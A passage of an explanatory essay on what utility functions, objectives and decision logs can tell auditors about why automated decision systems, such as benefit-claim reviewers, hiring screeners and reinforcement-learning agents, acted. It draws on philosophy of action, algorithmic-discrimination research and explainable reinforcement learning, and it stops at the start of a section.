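# What utility functions and decision logs reveal about why an automated system acted

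## What does it mean to know why an automated system acted?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that software makes, or that an official makes mostly by following the software. Welfare offices use such software to pick claims for investigation, employers to sort applicants, and banks to grant or refuse loans. The people affected often want to know why a decision was made, and so do courts, auditors and journalists. A common answer is that nobody has to guess, because the designers wrote down what the system is for and the system stored a record of what it did. How good that answer is depends on which of at least three meanings of "why" is intended.

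The definition deliberately includes partial automation. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), a philosophical study that also analyses sixteen guidelines, treats automation as delegation, in which a person hands part of a task to a machine and remains responsible for doing so. On that view, having a person sign off at the end changes little. A risk score in a criminal case may deserve more scrutiny than a fully automatic translation of company news for a financial newspaper.

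### Audits, objectives and logs

An audit examines a system against a stated standard to hold someone to account. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the term to the official examination of oral accounts in Roman times. He distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine whether the organisation behind the system has adequate procedures. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a forum, such as a regulator or a court, being able to request information from whoever acted, discuss it with them, and impose a sanction.

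Some audits do not require knowing why a system acted. An auditor can count wrong refusals, for example, without explaining any of them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability (whether outsiders can check a system against a standard) from explainability (whether people can understand how it works). But some standards concern the reasons for a decision. If a rule forbids choosing people for investigation because of their origin, a count of errors is not enough to show whether the system followed it.

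Five technical terms recur in the argument about whether software makes its reasons plain.

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large or as small as possible. A *utility function* is an objective that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Since an action seldom has a certain outcome, a system of this kind works with *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

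$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

$a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the system takes the action, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The system computes the expected utility of every available action and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A *policy*, in the technical sense, is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. It is distinct from government policy, which may be mentioned in the same files. The objective ranks outcomes, while the policy determines what the system does when a claim comes in. A *decision log* is the stored record of a decision, typically including the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold, the outcome and any change a human made.

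### Three kinds of system

How these terms apply depends on the software.

The simplest kind of automated system follows fixed rules. For example, a program might refuse housing benefit when an applicant's recorded income exceeds a limit. Its policy is the code, which a programmer can read. It usually has no utility function, and the rule's purpose is recorded in the statute or design documents, if anywhere.

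A trained model that scores cases works differently. Developers supply past cases with known results, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those results. The model then scores each new case, and the system acts according to a threshold that people set. The objective here is commonly a measure of prediction error, such as the gap between predicted and recorded overpayments. The policy is the model and the threshold together, and nobody wrote the model's part by hand.

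A language-model agent is the newest of the three. A language model is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary words and a set of tools, and it works in steps, such as opening a case file, querying a register, drafting a letter and sending it. Several objectives shaped the model at different stages of its training, and none of them has to be a utility function over the outcomes of a benefit claim. The agent's log can contain the steps it took and text that reads like a statement of reasons.

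### Cause, aim and justification

One can answer the question of why a system acted by giving the *cause* (what produced the action), the *aim* (what somebody meant the action to achieve) or the *justification* (what makes the action right or lawful).

Philosophers make similar distinctions about people's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations somebody acts on, and explanatory reasons, which explain why the action took place. In one of its examples, a Chancellor (the British finance minister) introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction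 in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it is not her motivating reason.

What motivates an action can also differ from what explains it. Othello is motivated to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity, but the infidelity cannot explain the killing because it never happened. The explanation is that he believed it did. In much the same way, when software refuses a claim based on income the claimant never had, the stored record of that income explains the refusal.

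Cause, aim and justification match the philosophers' terms only roughly. The encyclopedia does not count a goal as a motivating reason, because a goal is not a consideration that one acts on, but "aim" here means the goal. "Cause" also includes faults and accidents that nobody would call reasons. AI researchers usually distinguish explanation from justification. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cites a survey article for this distinction, in which a justification describes why a decision is good and may or may not do so by describing how the system made it.

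The hard part is the connection between reasons and causes, and the standard text on it is Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). In his account, a person's primary reason for an action combines a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a want, a value or a sense of duty, with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one action under several descriptions, and the wish to turn on the light explains the flipping of the switch but not the alerting of the prowler. An auditor meets the same structure when a system selects the claims most likely to contain errors and, in doing so, selects mostly claims from one neighbourhood. The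 designers' aim explains the selection described as a search for errors, but not the selection described as a focus on one neighbourhood, although the effect on that neighbourhood is just as real.

Davidson's central argument starts from the observation that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, a lack of time later and the pleasure of annoying an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. Davidson held that the real reason is the one that caused the action, and the entry presents him as claiming that nothing else could distinguish it from the other. His opponents, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by placing it in an intelligible pattern, without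 any causal claim. He replied that this leaves open how the reason and the action in the pattern are connected.

*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives Davidson most of the credit for making the causal view dominant. Hieronymi (2011), however, holds in *Reasons for Action* that Davidson's answer has generated some confusion about reasons for action, and offers a different account of how an agent's own reasons explain an action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, describes a problem case that Davidson himself raised. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. So the reason must cause the action in the right way, and that way is difficult to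 specify.

Much of this applies to software too. A utility function resembles a pro attitude, and a system's probability estimates resemble beliefs. Together they give a reason that fits the action in the log. As with the vacuum cleaner, that fit is not enough. The auditor also needs evidence that this objective and these estimates produced the action, rather than, say, a fallback rule for empty data fields.

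Some programs represent their goals and beliefs explicitly. *Belief–desire–intention* agents run on a tree of goals and sub-goals, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes how to answer "why did you do X?" by going up the tree from X to the goals above it, then adding the relevant beliefs and preferences. The method returns six such factors for one small step, fetching one's own card. Designers write no such tree into scoring models or language models. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the further question of how AI systems, which presumably lack mental states, can have reasons at all, and whether a theory of AI explanation should borrow from motivating reasons or from explanatory ones. An audit of a public body can make some progress without an answer, because legislators, officials and suppliers certainly have aims.

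### One refused claim

Suppose a man applies for housing benefit and a program refuses him. The cause is that the program matched him to the payroll record of another man with the same name and date of birth, and those wages put the applicant over the income limit. The aim of the income check is to keep the money for households below the limit. The justification given in the refusal letter is false, because his real income is under the limit. But the refusal is still justified under the benefit's rules, because he has savings above the legal ceiling, which nobody checked.

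All three answers are correct, and none can replace another. If the office tells him only the aim, he cannot find the mistaken record. If it tells him only the cause, he will expect to get the money once someone corrects the record. If it tells him only about the savings, other people will still be refused because of the faulty matching.

"The aim" is a simplification, since the legislature, office and supplier may each have their own. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* describes a hypothetical supplier whose principles are sounder than those the administration asked for. The public does better under that supplier's software, but officials answerable to the public did not choose its goals. The paper also describes a personnel officer who uses rating software on job applicants. She says truthfully that the ratings seem the fairest and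 most accurate way to rank them in the time she has, but she was poorly trained and does not know that the software is unsuitable for the post. Her truthful account of her aim gives a rejected applicant no information about what produced the ranking.

An investigator can also establish what caused a decision but learn little about its aim. Mökander recounts an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented CVs under white-sounding and black-sounding names. Similar CVs drew 50% more callbacks under the white-sounding names. The names caused the difference, but an investigator couldn't tell from the callbacks alone whether employers were hostile or were guessing what customers would like.

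### What an auditor may be given

According to Verma and colleagues, external auditors examine datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs, and the law may even require interviews. In practice, an auditor gets some of these, but seldom all.

| Material | What it consists of | Bears most directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The formula or training target, with its weights | The designers' aim |
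| Logs | Stored records of single decisions | The cause, as far as the system recorded it |
| Query access | The chance to submit test cases and read the outputs | The cause: which inputs change the result |
| Internals | Code and the model's learned numbers | The cause: how the result comes about |
| Documents | Design papers, contracts, manuals, legal assessments | Aim and justification |
| Staff | Interviews with officials and developers | Aim, and how people use the output |

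An auditor with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor inspect the system's internals. In both cases the auditor depends on the party being examined because, as Kun points out, a forum can often get detailed information only if that party cooperates.

### The benefits office and the claim under test

A hypothetical city office pays housing benefit and receives more claims each month than its staff can check, so software selects which claims to review before payment. For each claim, a trained model estimates the probability that the office would overpay. A utility function, which the office drew up with its supplier, assigns a number to each outcome. Catching an overpayment raises the number, while staff time and delay for a household whose claim was correct lower it. The software computes the expected utility of reviewing the claim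 and of paying it at once, then chooses the option with the higher figure. It logs both figures, along with the inputs, the model version and the outcome. A caseworker can overrule the choice, and the log records that too.

A claimant learns that her claim is under review and asks why. The office looks up the entry in the decision log and replies that reviewing her claim had a higher expected utility than the alternative.

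In its strong form, the claim under test is that the utility function, or the log entry that the software computed from it, is the reason the system acted, so reading it is enough to know why. Those drawn to this view often add that algorithms are easier to examine than people, whose motives can't be read directly. The weak form is that the function and the log are useful evidence of the reason, but an auditor has to weigh them together with other evidence.

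The strong form requires that the function in the file is the one the software ran, and that the two figures caused the claim to be sent to review. Even then, the claimant has a cause and an aim but no justification, since nothing in the entry shows that the office was entitled to give her delay the weight it did. A legal duty to give reasons may also require more than a number. The weak form requires much less. If the log shows a higher figure for paying at once, but the claim went to review with no caseworker's change on record, the auditor learns that something other than the recorded comparison affected the decision, and knows where to start looking.

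## What can an auditor learn from an objective that is written down?

If the benefits office gives an auditor its utility function, and she confirms that the software ran only that function, she can see which consequences the office counted and how heavily it weighed each one. A caseworker who chose claims by hand could hardly give her the same information, even if he wanted to. Much of the case for the transparency of automated decisions rests on this comparison with people.

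### What a designer has to specify

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) develops the comparison for American discrimination law, part of which depends on motive. An employer may not treat applicants worse because of their race or sex, and if no explicit rule does this, a court has to work out why the employer adopted a practice. This is hard when a person made the choice. A manager may say he picked applicants who seemed like "good workers", which could mean almost anything, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons. He also cannot reliably tell a court what he would have done if a rejected woman had been a man.

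A hiring algorithm, in their account, consists of two algorithms. The *screener* takes an applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction, such as her future sales. The *trainer* produces the screener from records of past employees. Before the trainer can run, someone has to choose the outcome it will predict, the inputs it may use and the past cases it will learn from. The outcome has to be more specific than "good workers." A police department that wants good officers must decide, for instance, whether to predict arrests or rapport with the community, and if it chooses arrests, it will tend to hire people who make a lot of them.

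Kleinberg and colleagues argue that once people have made these choices, the screener follows almost mechanically, because the training procedure selects and weights the inputs by how well they predict the outcome. An investigator who wants to know why the screener favours some applicants should therefore examine the choices. A firm can store these choices and hand them over, unlike a manager's motives.

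With these materials she can run tests that she couldn't run on a human decision-maker. She can change one characteristic of a rejected applicant and see whether the screener would now accept him. She can train a new screener on a different outcome to see how much of the gap between groups came from the firm's choice of outcome. If she trains her own screener from the same starting point and it predicts the outcome much better than the firm's, the firm may have weakened its screener on purpose. She can also feed the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still strongly preferred white applicants, that would suggest that somebody had hidden something in the trainer.

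A firm will also find it hard to explain away its choice of outcome afterwards. For example, it might train its model to predict punctual attendance and claim that it values punctuality above everything else. If its performance reviews and promotions have rewarded sales for years, the claim looks false. Kleinberg and colleagues consider such a contradiction much easier to obtain than a confession, but they do not think that comparing the firm's choice with its other options, or with its competitors' choices, proves discrimination by itself.

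The same materials help with rules that harm a group unintentionally. In one example, guards in a security firm's records appear to perform worse after more than thirty years in the job, so the firm's algorithm favors less experienced applicants, which puts older people at a disadvantage. A court may then have to decide whether the needs of the business justify the rule. An analyst can use the algorithm to produce a series of rankings, each less harsh on older applicants than the one before, and calculate how much job performance the firm would lose with each. The court must still decide whether the loss is worth bearing, but it doesn't have to rely on the firm's estimate of its size.

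Kleinberg and colleagues say all this applies only when an organisation makes the same kind of decision many times and somebody has kept fixed versions of the trainer, the screener and the training data. Web search and online advertising often don't meet these conditions, because firms retrain their models continually and may not store enough to reconstruct the system as it stood at a given moment. A legislature could require firms to keep these records. The paper compares this to the Dodd-Frank act, which after the financial crash of 2008 obliged American firms to keep a record of every swaps transaction. Many public bodies lack the staff to build such systems, so they buy them from companies that want to keep the workings secret. The companies can also charge high prices for updates, which may leave an agency using a model built on old data. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent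 Can Promote Equity*, a summary of the research, adds that the researchers expect firms to resist because of storage costs and trade secrets.

The argument has limits even when the files are complete. According to the paper, an input's presence in the model does not show that the input affects the outcome in the world, because the training procedure may have picked it as a stand-in for something correlated with it. Similarly, a model that never receives an applicant's race may be using a substitute for it. A recorded choice also does not reveal the motive behind it. A firm might measure output by hours at work because it dislikes idle computers, or because it expects women with children to score badly. The file would be identical in both cases, so the investigator would have to look for evidence of the motive in the firm's other conduct.

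### Health costs in place of health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had roughly the access that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. (Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both papers.) The team examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Outside researchers usually have only such a system's results, so they can document a disparity but can only guess at the mechanism. This team had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, along with records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

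The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for the programme, while the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

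The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this affected access to the programme. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The explanation for the racial disparity lay in the algorithm's objective. The developers had left race out of the inputs, so an auditor who searched for it there would have found nothing. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, Obermeyer and colleagues found average costs of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they were receiving less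 care. The algorithm therefore gave patients who went without treatment lower scores than equally sick patients who received it.

Knowing the target also made a repair possible. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a replacement target. It combined predicted costs with predicted health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

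This is strong evidence that access to an objective can explain a pattern of decisions, but reading the objective would not have been enough. "Predict total costs" contains no hint of race, and it was the normal choice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. The researchers found the fault because they could compare costs with a separate record of how ill the patients were. The objective also did not explain why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on other research, which suggests causes such as poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

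### The arithmetic of one review

The benefits office's utility function is short enough to work through by hand. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim contains an overpayment, $B$ the sum the office would recover, $c$ the cost of a review, and $w$ the weight on delaying a household whose claim was correct. $B$, $c$ and $w$ are amounts of money, and $w$ is the amount the office treats as equivalent to one such delay. Paying a claim at once has a utility of zero.

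If the claim does contain an overpayment, a review is worth $B - c$. If the claim is correct, the office has spent $c$ and caused a delay, so the review is worth $-c - w$. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected utility of a review:

$$EU(\text{review}) = p(B - c) + (1-p)(-c - w) = pB - c - w(1-p)$$

Suppose the office has set both $c$ and $w$ at 100, and a caseworker has time to review one more claim. Two are waiting. Claim A has a fairly high chance of a small overpayment, and claim B has a low chance of a large one.

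| | Claim A | Claim B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of overpayment, $p$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Sum recoverable, $B$ | 1,000 | 3,500 | |
| Expected recovery, $pB$ | 300 | 350 | +50 |
| Cost of review, $-c$ | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Expected burden, $-w(1-p)$ | −70 | −90 | −20 |
| Score | 130 | 160 | +30 |

The software sends claim B to review because B scores 30 higher. B's expected recovery is 50 higher, but the objective subtracts 20 more for B because its claimant is more likely to have done nothing wrong.

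The auditor can also calculate how far the result depends on the office's priorities. Raising $w$ by one lowers claim A's score by 0.7 and claim B's by 0.9, so claim B's lead is $50 - 0.2w$. The claims tie when $w$ is 250, and above that claim A comes first. Above about 278, the score for reviewing claim B is negative, so the office would do better to pay it at once. Above about 286, the same is true of claim A. The claimant in case B can therefore get a fairly exact answer. The software chose her claim because of the large sum at stake, despite an estimated chance of overpayment of only one in ten, and it would have chosen the other claim if the office had put more than two and a half times as much weight on delaying people like her.

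However, this answer depends on how the terms are grouped. An analyst could also write the function as $p(B + w) - (c + w)$. Every claim gets the same score as before, with claim A at 330 minus 200 and claim B at 360 minus 200. But claim B's lead is now a single advantage of 30, and the drawback of burdening a blameless household has disappeared from the comparison because $c + w$ is the same for both claims. Both versions are correct, but the original is more useful in an audit because it separates the recovery of money from the burden on claimants, which people may want to weigh differently. That preference doesn't follow from the arithmetic, so whoever chooses the grouping also influences what the explanation contains.

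### From a split score to an explanation in words

In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) described a program meant to let doctors use decision analysis, which compares options by expected utility, without having to follow a mathematical argument. The program worked on a decision tree, a diagram in which each branch is an option or a chance event. It first searched for the differences between two branches that accounted for the difference in expected utility, such as an extra risk in one branch or a higher probability of the same risk. It then applied an explanation technique to the most significant of these differences and turned the result into English, leaving out the formulas, probabilities and utilities.

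For the two benefit claims, such a program might write that claim B should come first because much more money is at stake, even though an error is less likely. That explanation is true and easy to understand, but without the numbers, nobody can work out that the order would reverse at a weight of 250. Langlotz and colleagues suggested that their explanations might be more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians, which is a reasonable goal for medical advice, but an auditor also needs to be able to check the explanation.

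Klein's doctoral thesis proposal, *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (1987), describes what a program must contain before anyone can explain its choices in this way. He distinguishes implicit from explicit models of choice. A program has an implicit model if the programmer fixed the order in which it tries things, or embedded the basis for that order in the code, so that the reasons stay in the programmer's head. In an explicit model, the considerations behind a choice appear as separate items, and a theory such as utility theory determines how they combine. The rule-based housing benefit program, with its fixed income limit, has an implicit model, while the function for selecting reviews is explicit.

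One of Klein's examples is a computer operator whose system is about to crash because a huge file is waiting for a printer that does not work. Deleting the file would anger its owner, another printer would use up expensive paper, and copying the file to tape would take a lot of work. Klein proposed to handle such choices with an additive value function, which scores each option on every consideration, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

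$$V(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, v_i(x)$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is the score of option $x$ on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that consideration. His planned system, UTIL, would use these scores and weights to explain a choice to its user, who could correct the function if the explanation was unconvincing. Klein and Shortliffe later returned to the problem in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1995). Klein calls the output a justification, but it can justify a choice only to someone who accepts the weights.

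Some systems take a series of actions, each of which affects what they can do next. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that the *reward function* assigns after each step. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the agent may learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then continues as usual. The agent picks the action with the highest value, but an auditor cannot tell from that single number what the agent gave up to get it.

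Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, deal with this by dividing the reward into types that mean something to people. The agent learns a separate value for each type, and the values add up to the total. An observer can then compare two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, type by type:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k} Q_k(s,a), \qquad \Delta_k = Q_k(s,a_1) - Q_k(s,a_2)$$

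Here $k$ runs over the types of reward, and $\Delta_k$ is the first action's advantage on type $k$. This is the same as splitting claim B's lead into +50 and −20, except that each figure now covers everything the agent expects to follow from the action.

With many types of reward, the list of differences gets long and becomes less helpful, and according to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) this is why the method has a second, shorter form. A *minimal sufficient explanation* gives the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In symbols, it is the smallest set $M$ of types for which

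$$\sum_{k \in M} \Delta_k > \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k < 0} |\Delta_k|$$

An agent that handles correspondence for the benefits office might have to decide whether to telephone a claimant or write to her. Telephoning is better by 40 on accuracy, 15 on speed and 5 on postage, but worse by 30 on staff time. Accuracy alone outweighs the loss of staff time, so the minimal explanation includes accuracy but omits the advantages in speed and postage. The shorter explanation is convenient for the claimant, but an auditor should ask for the full list, since the minimal explanation would also omit a small bonus for something that the office had no right to consider.

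Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, treats reward decomposition as a way to explain an agent's choice of a single action. He also describes work that combines it with policies divided into sub-tasks, so that people can follow both the overall plan and the individual step. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic algorithms and recommends that designers use it to find out why an agent has failed to learn. In these algorithms, one component selects actions and another estimates their value. The decomposition therefore describes estimates that guided the first component's training, and the agent need not compare them when it acts. If an agent does choose by comparing values, the decomposition shows the figures that determined its choice, although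 they may be poor predictions of outcomes.

### Where the probability and the weight came from

All these methods show how much each part of an objective contributed, but they do not explain the numbers that go in. In the benefits example, a small change in one of those numbers would have changed the result. If the model had estimated the chance of an overpayment in claim B at 9% instead of 10%, claim B would have scored 124, and the software would have reviewed claim A.

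The 10% came from a model that the supplier trained on past claims, and the office knows the true result only for claims that somebody checked. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how this can mislead a hiring algorithm. If a manager hires women only when they interview badly, and interviews help predict performance, the records will make women in general look less productive than they are. The benefits office could have a similar problem if caseworkers used to check claims from one district only after a tip-off. The checked claims from that district would then contain unusually many overpayments, and unless the tip-offs are in the data, the model would overestimate $p$ for every ordinary claimant there. The error would not show in the utility function, which the software would apply correctly to the inflated figure.

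The auditor cannot tell from the function or the score why $w$ was set to 100. An official may have estimated what a late payment costs a family in borrowing and missed rent. The supplier may have delivered the software with 100 as a default that nobody changed. Or a manager may have adjusted $w$ until the number of reviews matched the number of staff. Claim B scores 160 in each case. To find out which happened, the auditor would have to look in contracts, meeting notes and interviews, where she might also learn whether the person who chose 100 had the authority to do so.

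## Do logged utilities show what the system was trying to bring about?

Suppose the benefits office receives a third claim, C. The model estimates a 0.2 chance of an overpayment, from which the office would recover 1,550. With $c$ and $w$ still at 100, a review of claim C scores $310 - 100 - 80 = 130$. Claim A, with a 0.3 chance of recovering 1,000, also scored 130. If the log contains only the final scores, an auditor can't tell that the office is pursuing a smaller but more likely recovery with claim A than with claim C.

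Many other claims would get the same score. With these weights, a review scores 130 whenever $p(B + 100) = 330$, which is true of both an even chance of recovering 560 and a one-in-ten chance of recovering 3,200. Even an auditor who knows the whole utility function can't tell from the score which outcome was behind it. The office can easily fix this by logging $p$ and $B$, or the separate terms of the score, as in reward decomposition.

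The problem is harder when a system takes many steps, because a single number sums up a long series of future events. An auditor without the utility function has to infer it from what the system does, which is difficult because many functions can produce the same behaviour.

### Two futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) try to explain a reinforcement-learning agent's action by the outcome the agent was pursuing. They argue that this outcome can't be recovered after training from the agent's values $Q(s,a)$, which only add up the reward it expects.

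Their proof uses a decision process with two moves. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and can go up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, with no reward for either move. From $s_1$, going up again ends the process with a reward of 2, and going down ends it with a reward of 1. From $s_2$ the rewards are reversed, so going down earns 2 and going up earns 1. Future rewards count in full, which gives the two first moves these values:

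$$Q(s_0, \text{up}) = 0 + \max(2, 1) = 2, \qquad Q(s_0, \text{down}) = 0 + \max(1, 2) = 2$$

The agent has two best plans, going up twice and going down twice, and they end in different places. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which plan the agent will follow.

In the benefits office, the upper path might be to ask a claimant for her payslips and then correct her award. The lower path might be to suspend her claim and then close it when she doesn't reply. If the reward function gives 2 points for any settled case, both paths have the same value, even though they lead to different results for the claimant.

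According to Theorem 1 of the paper, a post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any decision process with several optimal policies. This is broader than the example supports, since the example shows only that a value alone does not identify the future it summarises. That is enough to rule out some methods, such as training a second model to predict an agent's future from the conduct of earlier agents with similar values. But an auditor may have much more than one value. If she has all six values in the example and knows where each move leads, she can see that the agent will go up from $s_1$ and down from $s_2$. The log records which first move it made. If the environment involves chance, she could run the agent's policy in a simulator many times and count the results.

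A simulator shows what an agent will do, but the agent's training may have led it to predict something else. Yau and colleagues compare two agents that play blackjack, a card game in which a player who draws past 21 loses. One was well trained, and the other learned from a small, fixed set of stored games. The second agent stops drawing cards early because it overestimates the risk of going over 21. A simulation reveals the early stops, but not the overestimate that caused them. Similarly, a benefits agent might close cases too quickly because few claimants in its training data answered letters. An auditor who saw only the closures might conclude that the designers had rewarded speed.

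### Recording expected states during training

Yau and colleagues propose to collect the missing information while the agent learns. Next to the table of values, the training program keeps a second table, which they call a *belief map*. For each state and action, the map $H_{s,a}$ records how often the agent can expect to pass through every other combination of state and action afterwards. Whenever training changes a value, it makes a matching change to the map:

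$$H_{s,a} \leftarrow H_{s,a} + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H_{s',a^*} - H_{s,a}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The next state is $s'$, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value there. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later events. The rule has the same form as the ordinary update for values, except that it adds up visits instead of rewards.

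If the map and the values belong together, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results should give back the value:

$$\sum_{x,b} H_{s,a}(x,b)\, R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$$

The sum runs over all states $x$ and actions $b$. In the small decision process, the map for going up contains one visit to "up from $s_0$", worth 0, and one to "up from $s_1$", worth 2. The map for going down contains one visit to "down from $s_0$", worth 0, and one to "down from $s_2$", worth 2. Both maps add up to 2, but an auditor can see which future each total stands for. Yau and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated taxi task, where the maps for an agent's best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good.

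An incorrect map can pass this consistency check. If somebody swapped the two maps in the example, each would still add up to 2. The better reason to trust a map is the way the training program built it. Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero and receive matching updates, they remain consistent throughout training.

A belief map also includes states that nobody was aiming for. In Davidson's example, a map for flipping the switch would include the alerted prowler as well as the lit room. The auditor therefore also needs the rewards to separate the expected states that raised the action's value from those that didn't affect it.

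The guarantee holds only for tables. When there are too many states to list, developers use *deep networks*, large models with many layers of adjustable numbers, to estimate the values, and a second network can estimate the map. These networks start from random numbers, so the map and the values disagree before training begins, and the first step of the proof fails. The two can still come close to agreement during training, and Yau and colleagues obtained informative maps this way. But they warn that a faulty map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable.

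A public body that wants such a map has to ask for it before the supplier trains the agent. An auditor who arrives later can estimate what the trained agent will do, but not which predictions shaped its values during training.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

So far, the auditor has had access to the system's objective. If a supplier withholds it, she may try to infer it from the system's behaviour. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour.

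The least serious obstacle is that the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. If the office doubled $B$, $c$ and $w$, claims A and B would score 260 and 320 instead of 130 and 160, and the software would still choose claim B. In general, replacing $U$ with $kU + m$ leaves the choices unchanged for any positive $k$ and any $m$. This matters little to an auditor, because both functions rank the outcomes in the same way.

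*Potential-based shaping* can mislead her more. An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. A careless addition can spoil the result, for example if the agent discovers that it can go round in circles and collect the same small reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that leave the best policy unchanged:

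$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, which is 0 for states that end the task. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Over a whole task these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment.

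Suppose an agent can settle a benefit claim at once for a reward of 7, or ask the claimant for evidence first and then settle it for 10. There is no discounting, and the potential is 0 at the start and the end. The developers can choose any potential for the state in which the agent has asked for evidence:

| Step | No shaping | Potential of 5 | Potential of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | 0 | 5 | −20 |
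| Settle after asking | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Total with evidence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Settle at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The best policy is the same in all three versions. But an auditor who found a reward of 5 for requesting evidence might think the designers valued such requests for their own sake, and a penalty of 20 would suggest the opposite. Even a written objective can contain terms that were only meant to help with training, and the auditor would have to check the design notes to find out which ones.

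A developer may also have guided the agent through its initial values instead of its rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given suitable initial values learns in the same way as one given potential-based shaping rewards. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two agents apart by their behaviour, although their reward functions and stored values differ.

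### What unlimited observation leaves open

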